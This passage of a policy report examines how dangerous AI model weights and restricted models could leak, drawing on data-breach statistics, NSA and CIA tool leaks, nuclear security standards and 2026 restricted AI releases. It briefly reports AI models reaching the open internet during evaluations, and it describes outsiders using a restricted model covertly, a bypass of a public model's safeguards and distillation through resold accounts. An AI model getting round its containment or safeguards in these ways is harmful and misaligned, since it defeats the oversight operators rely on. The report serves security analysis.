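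Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) reached a less extreme result in *Hype and Heavy Tails*. They fitted statistical models to more than 2,200 American breaches over about ten years and found that a log-normal distribution described the breach sizes, meaning that the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. Under this distribution, huge breaches are still much more common than an ordinary bell curve would predict, but the average size is finite. They also found that breaches had not become larger or more frequent over the decade. A few enormous incidents can look like a trend even when nothing has changed. They estimated a 31% chance of an American breach of at least 10 million records in the following year.

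The two distributions look similar over most of the data and differ mainly for the rarest, largest events. Those events matter most to an operator planning for a catastrophe, but there is the least evidence about them, so it is hard to tell which distribution is right.

In Maillart and Sornette's data, the largest possible loss grew faster than the organisation, roughly as its size to the power 1.3. At that rate, an organisation ten times as large could lose about 20 times as many records in one breach. This is an argument against putting all customer records in one database, since a thief who broke into one of ten smaller databases could take only the records in it. The data do not prove that mergers cause larger losses, because the researchers compared organisations of different sizes and did not follow companies through mergers.

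The database argument does not apply when each site holds a full copy of a model, because a breach of even the smallest site can expose the whole model. It applies better when sites hold separate models or technical knowledge, since one site may hold much more than another.

### The NSA's attack tools

Hacking tools are a closer precedent for dangerous AI than personal records are. Intelligence agencies build them in secret, limit who can access them, and keep them on guarded networks. A thief can copy them as easily as any other file and use them against people with no connection to the agency.

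In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017 it released a set that included a tool for breaking into unprotected Windows computers. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

Four weeks after the release, on 12 May, a malicious program called WannaCry used the published tool to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries. It locked people's files and demanded money. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and health trusts in England. The United States blamed North Korea. On 27 June another program, NotPetya, used tools from the same release. It was disguised as ransomware, but its purpose was destruction. It began in Ukraine and soon disabled companies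 elsewhere, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. American prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers and said that three victims alone had lost nearly $1 billion.

Neither total measures the harm from the leak alone. NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, so it would have done some damage without the NSA's tools. Both attacks also depended on computers whose owners had not installed the fix. But two hostile states used the tools within eleven weeks of their publication, so the leak almost certainly made the attacks worse.

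The public still doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers obtained the tools or which safeguard failed. Two other cases show that people with access could remove a lot of material. Harold Martin, a contractor, took home as much as 50 terabytes of secret files over about two decades, according to prosecutors. Nghia Pho, who worked on developing hacking tools at the NSA, took classified material home for about five years. Their homes became, in effect, extra sites that the agency didn't guard. Both men pleaded guilty, but neither was charged with giving anything to the Shadow Brokers.

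The tools may have leaked by a second route. In 2019 Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had been using versions of some of them since at least March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. If so, the group acquired part of the capability without breaking into the place where the agency stored it, and distillation poses a similar problem for AI.

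### The CIA's own explanation

In March 2017 WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents, began releasing files on the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The files came from the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the part of the agency that built the tools. A CIA task force finished an internal report on the leak that October, and Senator Ron Wyden published a heavily redacted version in 2020.

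The task force estimated that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. It found that most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments, that users shared administrators' passwords, and that nothing effective stopped people from copying files to removable drives. Old files stayed available to users indefinitely, and the system did not properly record what users did. The task force thought the centre had put building new tools ahead of protecting existing ones.

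Because of the poor records, the CIA did not notice the theft for about a year and learned of it when WikiLeaks announced the release. The task force acknowledged that if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead, the agency might still not have known. An absence of known thefts is therefore weak evidence of good security.

A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former developer at the centre, in 2022. He had copied backup files using administrator access that his managers believed they had revoked. Prosecutors said the leak had cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars and harmed its ability to gather intelligence abroad. No attack on the scale of WannaCry followed. WikiLeaks published mostly documents and held back most of the working code, so fewer people could use the tools directly.

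The size of model weights, which take up terabytes, may protect them less than it seems to. The CIA's upper estimate of how much data it lost and the amount Harold Martin took home are both large enough to include a model's weights. The volume alone didn't raise an alarm in time in either case. However, Martin had about twenty years, and the CIA's range is wide mainly because the agency couldn't establish what was missing.

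### The Trenchant executive

Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris, develops hacking tools for the US government and some of its allies. Its former general manager, Peter Williams, an Australian, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets. American prosecutors said he took at least eight components of the company's tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as one of its customers. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

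Williams had extensive access to the company's secure networks and, according to court papers, copied the material to a portable drive. The company seems to have lacked any check that a senior manager could not bypass, such as requiring a second person to approve each copy. While still selling the tools, he helped oversee the company's investigation of a leak. An operator therefore needs someone outside the normal chain of command who can investigate its leaders.

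Prosecutors put Trenchant's loss at more than $35 million, but that figure measures damage to the company's business and is little guide to the harm to others. Nobody has published a list of attacks that used the stolen components. The broker had a reason to keep the components secret, because a software company would fix the vulnerabilities if it learned of them. A thief who sells a capability privately may therefore keep it useful for longer than one who publishes it, and the victims may never learn where an attack came from.

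### What these leaks imply for model weights

All three organisations kept their tools away from the public and chose who could use them. In the CIA and Trenchant cases, a trusted person took a large part of the collection. Moving the tools to fewer buildings would not have stopped either man if he had kept the same access. Dividing the tools into compartments would have limited what each could take, and a rule against copying files alone would have made the theft harder.

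Hacking tools also differ from models in ways that affect how much harm a theft does. Once a tool is public, the maker of the software it attacks can fix the flaw, and the tool becomes less useful as owners install the fix. Stolen weights have no such general remedy, and a model that finds new flaws can keep finding them after its developer learns of the theft. However, running a large model requires suitable chips, while the attackers who used the NSA's tools needed hardly any computing power.

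WannaCry and NotPetya therefore give an idea of how quickly strangers can exploit a leaked cyber capability, but not of how much damage stolen weights could cause.

### Stores that never leaked

*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, by Ladish and Heim, uses notable security failures, such as the theft of data from the chip company Nvidia, to illustrate how difficult it is to protect AI developers. These examples show that even important organisations can have poor security, but not how often organisations fail, because secrets that are kept don't generate incident reports.

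Estimating the risk of a leak from past cases also requires the number of comparable stores and the years each operated. Suppose three stores of attack tools leaked over ten years. The yearly risk per store was about 3% if there were ten such stores in the world, and about 0.3% if there were 100. Intelligence agencies do not publish the number of stores, so the three cases above are compatible with either rate.

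Undetected thefts make the estimate too low. If operators notice only half of all thefts, the true risk is twice what the known cases suggest. Some operators cannot tell whether a theft occurred. After the SolarWinds attack, six of the 23 civilian agencies reported that they lacked enough records to determine what had happened on their networks.

Publicity can also distort the comparison between central and scattered systems. In an invented example, ten central stores each have a 2% yearly risk of a leak, and the public hears about every leak. A hundred small sites each have a 4% risk, but the public hears about only one leak in twenty. Over ten years, the central stores have two leaks on average and the small sites have 40, yet the public learns of about two from each group. Each small site is twice as likely to leak as a central store, but dividing the known leaks by the number of sites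 would make it look ten times safer.

The two Exchange attacks also received unequal attention. The central failure of 2023 led to an official inquiry that interviewed 20 organisations. The 2021 attack had far more victims, but officials told GAO that there would be no formal review of it. The public therefore knows much more about one company's mistakes than about why thousands of owners were slow to repair their servers.

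Breach-notification laws introduce another bias because they mainly require organisations to disclose losses of personal data, so that the people affected can protect themselves. A company that loses source code or model weights may have no comparable duty. The statistical studies therefore rest largely on thefts of personal data, which are not the kind of theft an AI developer fears most.

Better evidence would require a list of sites that includes those with no incidents, a duty to report thefts of weights, and regular tests of whether each site would notice a theft. A regulator could keep the list confidential and still publish incident rates. Without such evidence, known leaks are more useful for showing which safeguards fail than for estimating how often they fail.

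## What has happened to AI models released to a few

### Thefts of weights and of technical knowledge

Attack tools have leaked from the NSA, the CIA and Trenchant, but no theft of a leading AI developer's model weights has been publicly confirmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known cases as of December 2025, and none had become public a year later. The nearest case is the October 2026 break-in at Fireworks, where criminals accessed a few customers' unfinished model weights.

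This record would be more reassuring if the developers had better security. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times described assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek summary of the story, explains that a company at this level can repel ordinary cyberattacks but is exposed to espionage by technically advanced states. Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more in defending against such states. OpenAI replied that it has many layers of protection and uses AI in them. The rating comes from two unnamed people, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify it. If the rating is right, a state might already have a leading model without the developer knowing, since even the CIA took about a year to learn that its tools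 had been stolen.

Employees have taken technical knowledge. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer in Thiergart's example, moved more than 500 confidential files about the hardware and software of Google's AI training data centres to his personal cloud account over roughly a year. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports prosecutors' claim that an intern used Ding's identification card to make him seem to be at the office while he was in China promoting his own company. In September 2026 a judge sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison for stealing trade secrets. The judge had already overturned his conviction for economic espionage because the evidence did not prove that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit.

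In a more recent case, prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The charge is unproven. Guarding the weights more closely offers little protection against either method.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to put on general sale. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic therefore let only members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, use the model, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. It named eleven outside launch partners, including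 Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and added more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Press reports that mention only 40 firms seem to leave out the launch partners.

People outside the programme were using the model on the day of the announcement. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes them as members of a private Discord channel. One of them did contract work for Anthropic and could log in to the company's system for outside vendors. The group combined this access with information from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, a third-party open-source tool.

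The group reportedly asked the model only for harmless things, such as simple websites. According to Tom's Hardware, the group did this to keep Anthropic from noticing. Bloomberg's source said the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models.

On 21 April, two weeks after the launch, Anthropic said it was looking into the matter. AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes a spokesperson referring to "a report claiming unauthorised access" through a vendor's environment. This wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic heard about the group from outside rather than through its own monitoring. The company had found no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment or that anyone had compromised its own systems. It does not seem to have published a fuller account since.

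Nobody has reported that the weights leaked. The group could use the model but didn't have its weights, so the incident did little harm. It might have done more if the same people had wanted to attack a hospital, because two weeks is long enough to break into many networks.

How the intruders got in is more worrying than the damage they did. Anthropic had chosen about 50 organisations with some care, but the intruders came in through a contractor that helped to develop its models, so the list of approved users didn't cover every access point. A developer that wants to know how many people can reach a restricted model also has to count its vendors' staff and anybody who can borrow a login from them.

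### More users and more programmes

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries would join the project's approved users, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

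Such growth makes unauthorised use more likely. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance a year (an invented figure) of letting an outsider use the model. The chance that at least one does so in a year is 39.5% with 50 organisations and 86.6% with 200. Stricter entry requirements would offset this increase only if they cut the risk at each organisation to about 0.25%. Anthropic also expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools available. With that many users, some unauthorised use is practically certain, so the operator has to rely on noticing it quickly.

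Anthropic has kept later versions restricted too. By November 2026 it offered Mythos 5.2 to security teams and life scientists who passed its checks. By default it keeps records of their use for 30 days to look for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted model is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which the company sells to the public with safeguards that block or limit risky requests.

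An outsider could get the abilities of Mythos 5.2 by defeating the safeguards on Fable 5.2, without getting into a vetted organisation. Every Fable account is therefore a possible access point to the same capability, although a much harder one to exploit. Ordinary models are also catching up with restricted ones. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's widely sold Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without its safeguards, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%.

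OpenAI made a similar choice in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that it is the first model OpenAI planned to release that reaches the "critical" level in its own cybersecurity rules, meaning that under the right conditions it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. In one test it used two such flaws, which OpenAI had not known about either. The company gave the full cyber features to a small group that included the US government and operators of critical infrastructure, but declined to name the companies. It planned to admit more users through a programme called Daybreak Blue after watching how the first group used the model.

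Other customers get a version that refuses more. In one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each rewording of a request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a request that Astra refuses for good reason may fail however often the user rewords it. But a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of how often a persistent user will succeed, so the operator also has to find and close accounts that keep trying.

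### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed a much blunter restriction of its own. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order required the company to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, but its other models stayed available.

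The letter gave no details of the danger. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic called the methods simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. Both claims could be true, but a weakness common in public models matters more when the underlying model can do more harm.

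About two weeks later, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to analyse and approve Fable 5. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, a less established source, Anthropic promised to report malicious use of its models and to work with the authorities on security for future ones. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

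The episode is the clearest demonstration so far that an operator can stop customers from using a model. Anthropic could also restore access in stages, which nobody could have done for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. But the same control exposes customers to a common-cause failure of availability, because hundreds of organisations that look independent all lose their tool at once if the one company that runs it has to switch it off.

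The order also depended on users' nationality, which developers had little reason to track. A hosting company knows which account sent a request, but often not the nationality of the person who typed it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for this. If Anthropic had been able to separate American users from foreign ones that day, it might not have had to disconnect everyone.

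In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default. Critics asked how officials decided which organisations to trust. That choice affects security as well as fairness, because even a small group may leak if officials favour well-known companies over careful ones.

### Where the weights are

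Limiting who can query a model does not by itself reduce the number of places that hold its weights. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through other companies' cloud services, including Amazon's and Google's, which run it in data centres in several regions. The number of full copies is not public.

Suppose two cloud companies and the developer each run a model in four regions, and each of these twelve sites has a 2% yearly risk of theft. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 21.5%. Consolidating the sites could be cheaper under a restricted release, because two hundred organisations need far fewer chips than the general public, and one or two well-guarded data centres might be enough to serve them.

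The Mythos models can't easily benefit from this. If Fable and Mythos share their weights, then the weights have to be at every site where Anthropic or its partners serve Fable, and the number of sites depends on public demand for Fable. To keep its most dangerous model at one site, a developer would have to keep that model out of its public products, or sell a separate model with the dangerous abilities removed. That would cost it a great deal of revenue.

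A single outside company that tests models can also be the common cause of several failures. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet, and that the same outside partner had built all four evaluations.

### Defenders who are left out

Many security professionals think that restricted releases do more harm than good. Some of them called on the government to lift the June controls because theizontal restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The companies behind the July letter on open-weight models made much the same case and, as CBS News reports, added that such models let people find and fix vulnerabilities. Defenders who can't search for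 flaws with the best tool may not find the one flaw an attacker needs before the attacker does.

Anthropic replies that it does not yet have strong and precise safeguards and that, as far as it knows, no other developer does either. A defender who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to use it can make the same request, so a model that helps all defenders would also help many attackers. Until somebody solves this, Anthropic would rather give the model to the organisations whose software the most people depend on. Their repairs also protect people who never use the model.

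Anthropic says that the first 50 or so partners to use its model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, roughly 200 each. Mozilla used the model to find and patch more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser, and everyone who updates Firefox gets those repairs. Anthropic also argues that checking, reporting and fixing flaws, which people still have to do, is now slower than finding them. If so, giving the model to thousands more organisations might mostly add to the number of flaws waiting to be checked and fixed.

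Most of these numbers come from Anthropic, which has not said how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners have fixed. AFP mentions that some have accused Anthropic of exaggerating the model's abilities, and Tom's Hardware notes that older models can find many of the same flaws, though more slowly. Patches also protect only those who install them, and some Microsoft Exchange customers were slow to do so in 2021.

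Hugging Face's trouble with closed models during the July 2026 break-in supports a narrower complaint. The company had a legitimate purpose and presumably could have proved who it was, but it had no way to get an exception within hours. A verification programme that admits defenders before they are attacked would remove much of this problem without making the model public.

Whether the general objection holds depends on which capabilities attackers have. While only vetted organisations can use a capability, restricting it gives defenders an advantage, even though most of them must wait for others to make repairs. Once criminals can download an equivalent model, the restriction no longer hinders them and mainly burdens the defenders who obey it.

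### Copying a model through its answers

Attackers can also get an equivalent model through distillation. Townsend (2026) notes in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that attackers try to learn how the original model reasons as well as collect its answers. Anyone who can query the model can collect some of its answers, so this leak vector grows with every account the operator opens.

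Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* gives figures of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. An operator that looks for unusually heavy users would miss most of these accounts, so it has to look for patterns they share.

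Cost is not much of an obstacle to copying a model from its answers. Mythos 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $640,000, under 1% of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. The copier still has to train its own model. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the original's ability such a copy keeps, and Anthropic warns that it may lack the original's safeguards.

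Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but resellers there do a large trade in access to it. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude. Some resellers set up shell companies abroad to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon. Cheng's *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* reports that brokers recruited people in Indonesia to open accounts and pass identity checks. One 24-year-old woman earned about a dollar and never learned who would use the account.

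These established reports are about ordinary Claude models, not Mythos. They are still relevant to restricted releases because they show that someone can get past an identity check by paying a real person a dollar to take it. The checks for Mythos apply to organisations and are presumably stricter, but resellers who already create shell companies have a reason to try to pass them. Most buyers seem to want a good programming tool, so resale would continue even if nobody used the models for distillation.

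A short list of users makes mass copying harder. To collect 16 million answers through 50 organisations, a copier would need a few of them to send hundreds of thousands or millions of extra requests, which an operator has a good chance of noticing. The operator is less likely to notice if those organisations already send millions of automated requests to scan their software.

Copiers can also get a model's answers without an account. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that they can buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop than direct querying. Any company that stores a model's answers could sell them or lose them in a breach. Anthropic plans to let some customers keep the monitored prompts and answers on their own systems instead of Anthropic's. This is better for the customers' privacy,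 but it would spread restricted models' answers across many more places.

### How long a restricted model stays rare

When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, it warned that similar capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. In June 2026 it expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

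80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that across dozens of tests the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so this lag is a rough guide to when anyone can download an equivalent model. For Mythos Preview, six and a half months after launch was late October 2026. But the estimate is an average over many abilities, and the gap in cybersecurity may be longer or shorter. In November Charles Li, an analyst at the security organisation TeamT5, said that Chinese models were reportedly narrowing the cybersecurity gap, which implies that it had not closed.

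A short lead reduces what secrecy can achieve but hardly affects the comparison between one site and ten. If only thefts in the first six and a half months matter, a single site with a 2% yearly risk has a 1.1% chance of a theft that counts. Ten such sites with full copies have a 10.4% chance, more than nine times as high. A theft halfway through that period gives the thief a lead of about three months over everyone else. The best protection therefore has to be in place when the developer finishes training, and an open vendor system does more harm on launch day than half a year later. A developer also keeps producing new models, so a thief with lasting access to its site would stay ahead of the public versions.

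The lead may be getting longer for cyberattacks in particular. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of recent models before releasing them. Alibaba published the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Its draft could also limit overseas use of language models it considers world-leading.

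If these policies last, open-weight models could fall further behind in cybersecurity while keeping pace in everything else. The policies came too late for models that are already public. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. It is also unclear how thoroughly the developers removed the offensive abilities. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, and may be able to restore some of what Tencent or Moonshot removed.

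## What nuclear security recommends for the operator of a site

Even if a restricted model stays rare for only half a year, its operator has to guard it during that time. The most detailed public advice on guarding a single dangerous site comes from nuclear security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published its recommendations as INFCIRC/225 since 1975. The fifth revision (Rev.5) dates from 2011. According to *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)* (2013), it was the first edition to recommend protection against insiders and against cyberattacks on a site's safety, security and accounting systems.

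A sixth revision is under way. WNTI, which represents companies that transport nuclear material, reported that the draft was at the fifth step of the agency's process in 2025. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) proposes changes, mostly about insiders, computers and new technology.

The recommendations are not binding by themselves, but governments write them into their own rules. The US export regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires countries that receive nuclear exports to provide protection at least comparable to what Rev.5 recommends. A government could similarly require developers to keep the weights of dangerous AI models only at sites that meet a published standard.

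### Protection in proportion to the harm

The IAEA recommends a graded approach. *A State's Physical Protection Regime*, a training document on Rev.5, defines this as protection proportional to the potential consequences of a malicious act. For theft, the grade depends mainly on the kind and amount of material. A site with at least 2 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing at least 5 kg of uranium-235, is in Category I, which requires the strongest protection. A site with between 500 grams and 2 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing between 1 and 5 kg of uranium-235, is in Category II. These figures apply to material that has not been made highly radioactive in a reactor. Category I material should be kept in an "inner area", a specially protected space within the site's guarded perimeter.

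The thresholds are deliberately low. A thief who stole only Category II amounts would have to succeed at least four times to get enough plutonium for a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

The operator has to grade model weights by testing what the model can do, because a complete copy takes up the same space whether or not the model can design a weapon. These tests are less certain than weighing nuclear material. The grade can also rise while the file stays the same, because people keep finding better ways to use an existing model, whereas uranium does not become more enriched in storage. The grade should fall once anyone can download an equivalent model. The operator therefore needs to repeat the tests and move the model to stronger protection if the results require it.

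Nuclear material categories also become outdated as technology changes. Some new reactors need uranium enriched to just under 20%, the threshold for highly enriched uranium. NTI wants the IAEA to study how attractive this fuel is to thieves and say clearly how operators should protect it.

### The attacker a site must defeat

A site's design basis threat is the strongest attack its defences must be able to stop. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) explains that American weapons facilities have to defeat a larger force than commercial power plants do, while some less dangerous sites have no such requirement. Bunn calls the choice of threat level inevitably political, because it balances operators' costs against the risk that society must accept from stronger attackers.

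In April 2003, 19 months after the attacks of September 2001, the American regulator raised the level of threat that power plants must be able to defend against. The details are secret, but the assumed attacking force was reportedly still far smaller than the four teams of four or five men who carried out the September attacks. Bunn wanted dangerous sites to be ready at least for what terrorists had already shown they could do. NTI suggests that power plants and sites with Category I material prepare for at least a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders in more than one team, and cooperation between the insider and the outsiders. It would add drones, cyberattacks, and plausible tactics that nobody has used yet.

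Writing the threat down makes security easier to test and argue about. Without a written description, an operator can dismiss a failed test as unrealistic, and a critic can always imagine a stronger attacker.

Defending against foreign states is the difficult part for AI. Nuclear sites mostly prepare for terrorists and criminals, and American rules do not require the owner of a power reactor to design it against attack by an enemy government. The developer of a leading model has to plan for states, because RAND ranks them among the most capable attackers and they have strong reasons to want the weights. But a company can't be expected to defeat a foreign intelligence service alone, so its government has to say which part of the defence it will provide.

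The description of the attacker would also differ, because the number of attackers matters little online, where one team can attack a hundred sites. A useful description might specify an attacker with two years to prepare, an accomplice among the system administrators, and knowledge of three software flaws unknown to the defenders. It would need frequent updates, since a delay of 19 months would span several generations of AI models.

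### Detection, delay and response

A nuclear site has several layers of protection, which have to detect thieves and delay them until guards can stop them. Suppose thieves want uranium from a vault, and guards strong enough to defeat them need eight minutes to arrive after an alarm. The table gives invented times for each part of the theft.

| Thieves' task | Time needed | Time left if the first alarm sounds as the task begins |
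|---|---|---|
| Cut the outer fence | 30 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Cross the yard | 30 seconds | 11.5 minutes |
| Break into the building | 2 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Break into the vault | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Pack the uranium | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Leave the site | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

If the fence alarm works, the guards have four minutes to spare. If the first alarm sounds when the thieves start on the vault, the guards have one minute to spare. If it sounds only once the vault is open, the thieves will have been gone for five minutes when the guards arrive. A stronger vault door that takes twelve minutes to break gives the guards six more minutes, but only if a sensor detects the thieves before they get through it, because delay before the first alarm doesn't help the guards.

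Somebody also has to decide whether the alarm is real. If that takes two minutes because a camera is broken, an alarm at the vault door comes one minute too late. This step failed in the Y-12 break-in, where guards assumed real alarms were false.

Now suppose the fence, building and vault door each have a sensor with an independent 80% chance of detecting the thieves. The chance of an alarm in time is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With the two-minute check, only the first two sensors are early enough, and the chance falls to 96%. If thieves also have a 5% chance of cutting the power to all the sensors, a common-cause failure, the chance with three sensors falls from 99.2% to 94.2%. An alarm stops the theft only if the guards then win the fight. If they win 85% of the time, even perfect sensors would stop only 85% of thefts, so the operator should spend the next dollar on the guards.

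The rule that delay counts only after detection also applies to protecting model weights. A slow outgoing connection is the closest equivalent to a vault door, because a thief has to move terabytes of data through it. The response can be much faster than at a nuclear site, since software can cut the connection within seconds of an alarm.

Other parts of the nuclear method transfer badly. Engineers can time how long a steel door resists a drill, but nobody can do that for the software that separates two networks, because an attacker may get through in a second or never, depending on whether they have found the right flaw. A thief who uses a stolen password is also harder to detect than one who cuts a fence, because he looks like an ordinary employee. And guards who arrive late at a nuclear site can still chase the thieves and recover the uranium, but the operator has no comparable way to recover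 the weights once a complete copy has left the network.

An AI site needs fences, locks and armed guards, because someone might walk out with a drive or attach a device to a server. But these measures do not stop remote attackers, so they deserve a smaller share of the budget than at a uranium store, where the thief or an accomplice has to be there in person.

### Counting what should be there

If thieves get past the sensors, regular accounting may reveal that material is missing. The operator adds what has arrived to the opening stock, subtracts what has left, and compares the result with a new measurement. A plant that starts with 1,000 kg, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg should have 1,020 kg. If the operator measures 1,016 kg, either 4 kg is missing or some of the measurements are wrong.

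An operator can count sealed containers exactly, but small measurement errors accumulate in a plant that works with powders and liquids. If a plant processes five tonnes a year with a combined measurement error of 0.2%, the normal uncertainty is 10 kg. A thief could take 5 kg, enough to count as Category I, and the loss would be half that uncertainty. Bunn and colleagues consider such plants a priority for closure partly for this reason.

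Insiders can exploit the uncertainty. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, Russia, took about 1.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium over several months, in amounts small enough to pass as normal production losses. The plant did not notice, and the police caught him by chance.

This kind of accounting can't detect a theft that leaves the original in place, because the operator's count of its files is still correct after somebody copies a model. The closest substitute is to account for data leaving the site. Suppose a model gives 100 million answers a day, each about 4 kilobytes long, so the site sends out 400 gigabytes of answers daily. If its monitoring misses discrepancies of up to 1%, a patient thief could take 4 gigabytes a day and have a two-terabyte model in 500 days. That is much better than no accounting, because by then the model would probably be out of date.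 But the operator would have to look for small, persistent discrepancies as well as large transfers.

An AI site can count physical objects, as a nuclear site does. It can keep a register of drives and servers, check it often, and destroy old drives in front of a witness.

### People with access

Insiders are probably the most serious problem in nuclear security. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, nobody noticed that the material was missing, which also suggests that insiders were involved. This evidence is selective because it leaves out outsiders who were caught before they could steal anything. Even so, it suggests that outsiders have rarely succeeded without inside help.

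The first defence is vetting, in which an employer or government checks criminal records, debts, foreign contacts and past employment before giving someone access. Vetting can exclude people with obvious problems, but it cannot predict who will need money or become angry five years later, so sites keep monitoring their staff's reliability after hiring. The US Department of Energy's programme for people with access to nuclear weapons and the most dangerous material includes yearly medical and psychological assessments, drug and alcohol tests, and reviews by supervisors.

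Bunn and Sagan list ten mistakes that organisations make about insiders. Managers assume that serious insider problems happen elsewhere, that background checks will solve them, that somebody will act on warning signs, and that insiders will not conspire. They rely on a single safeguard, assume that staff follow the rules, and forget that insiders know how the security works. They also neglect unhappy employees, overlook careless people who mean no harm, and focus so much on prevention that they have no plan to limit the damage.

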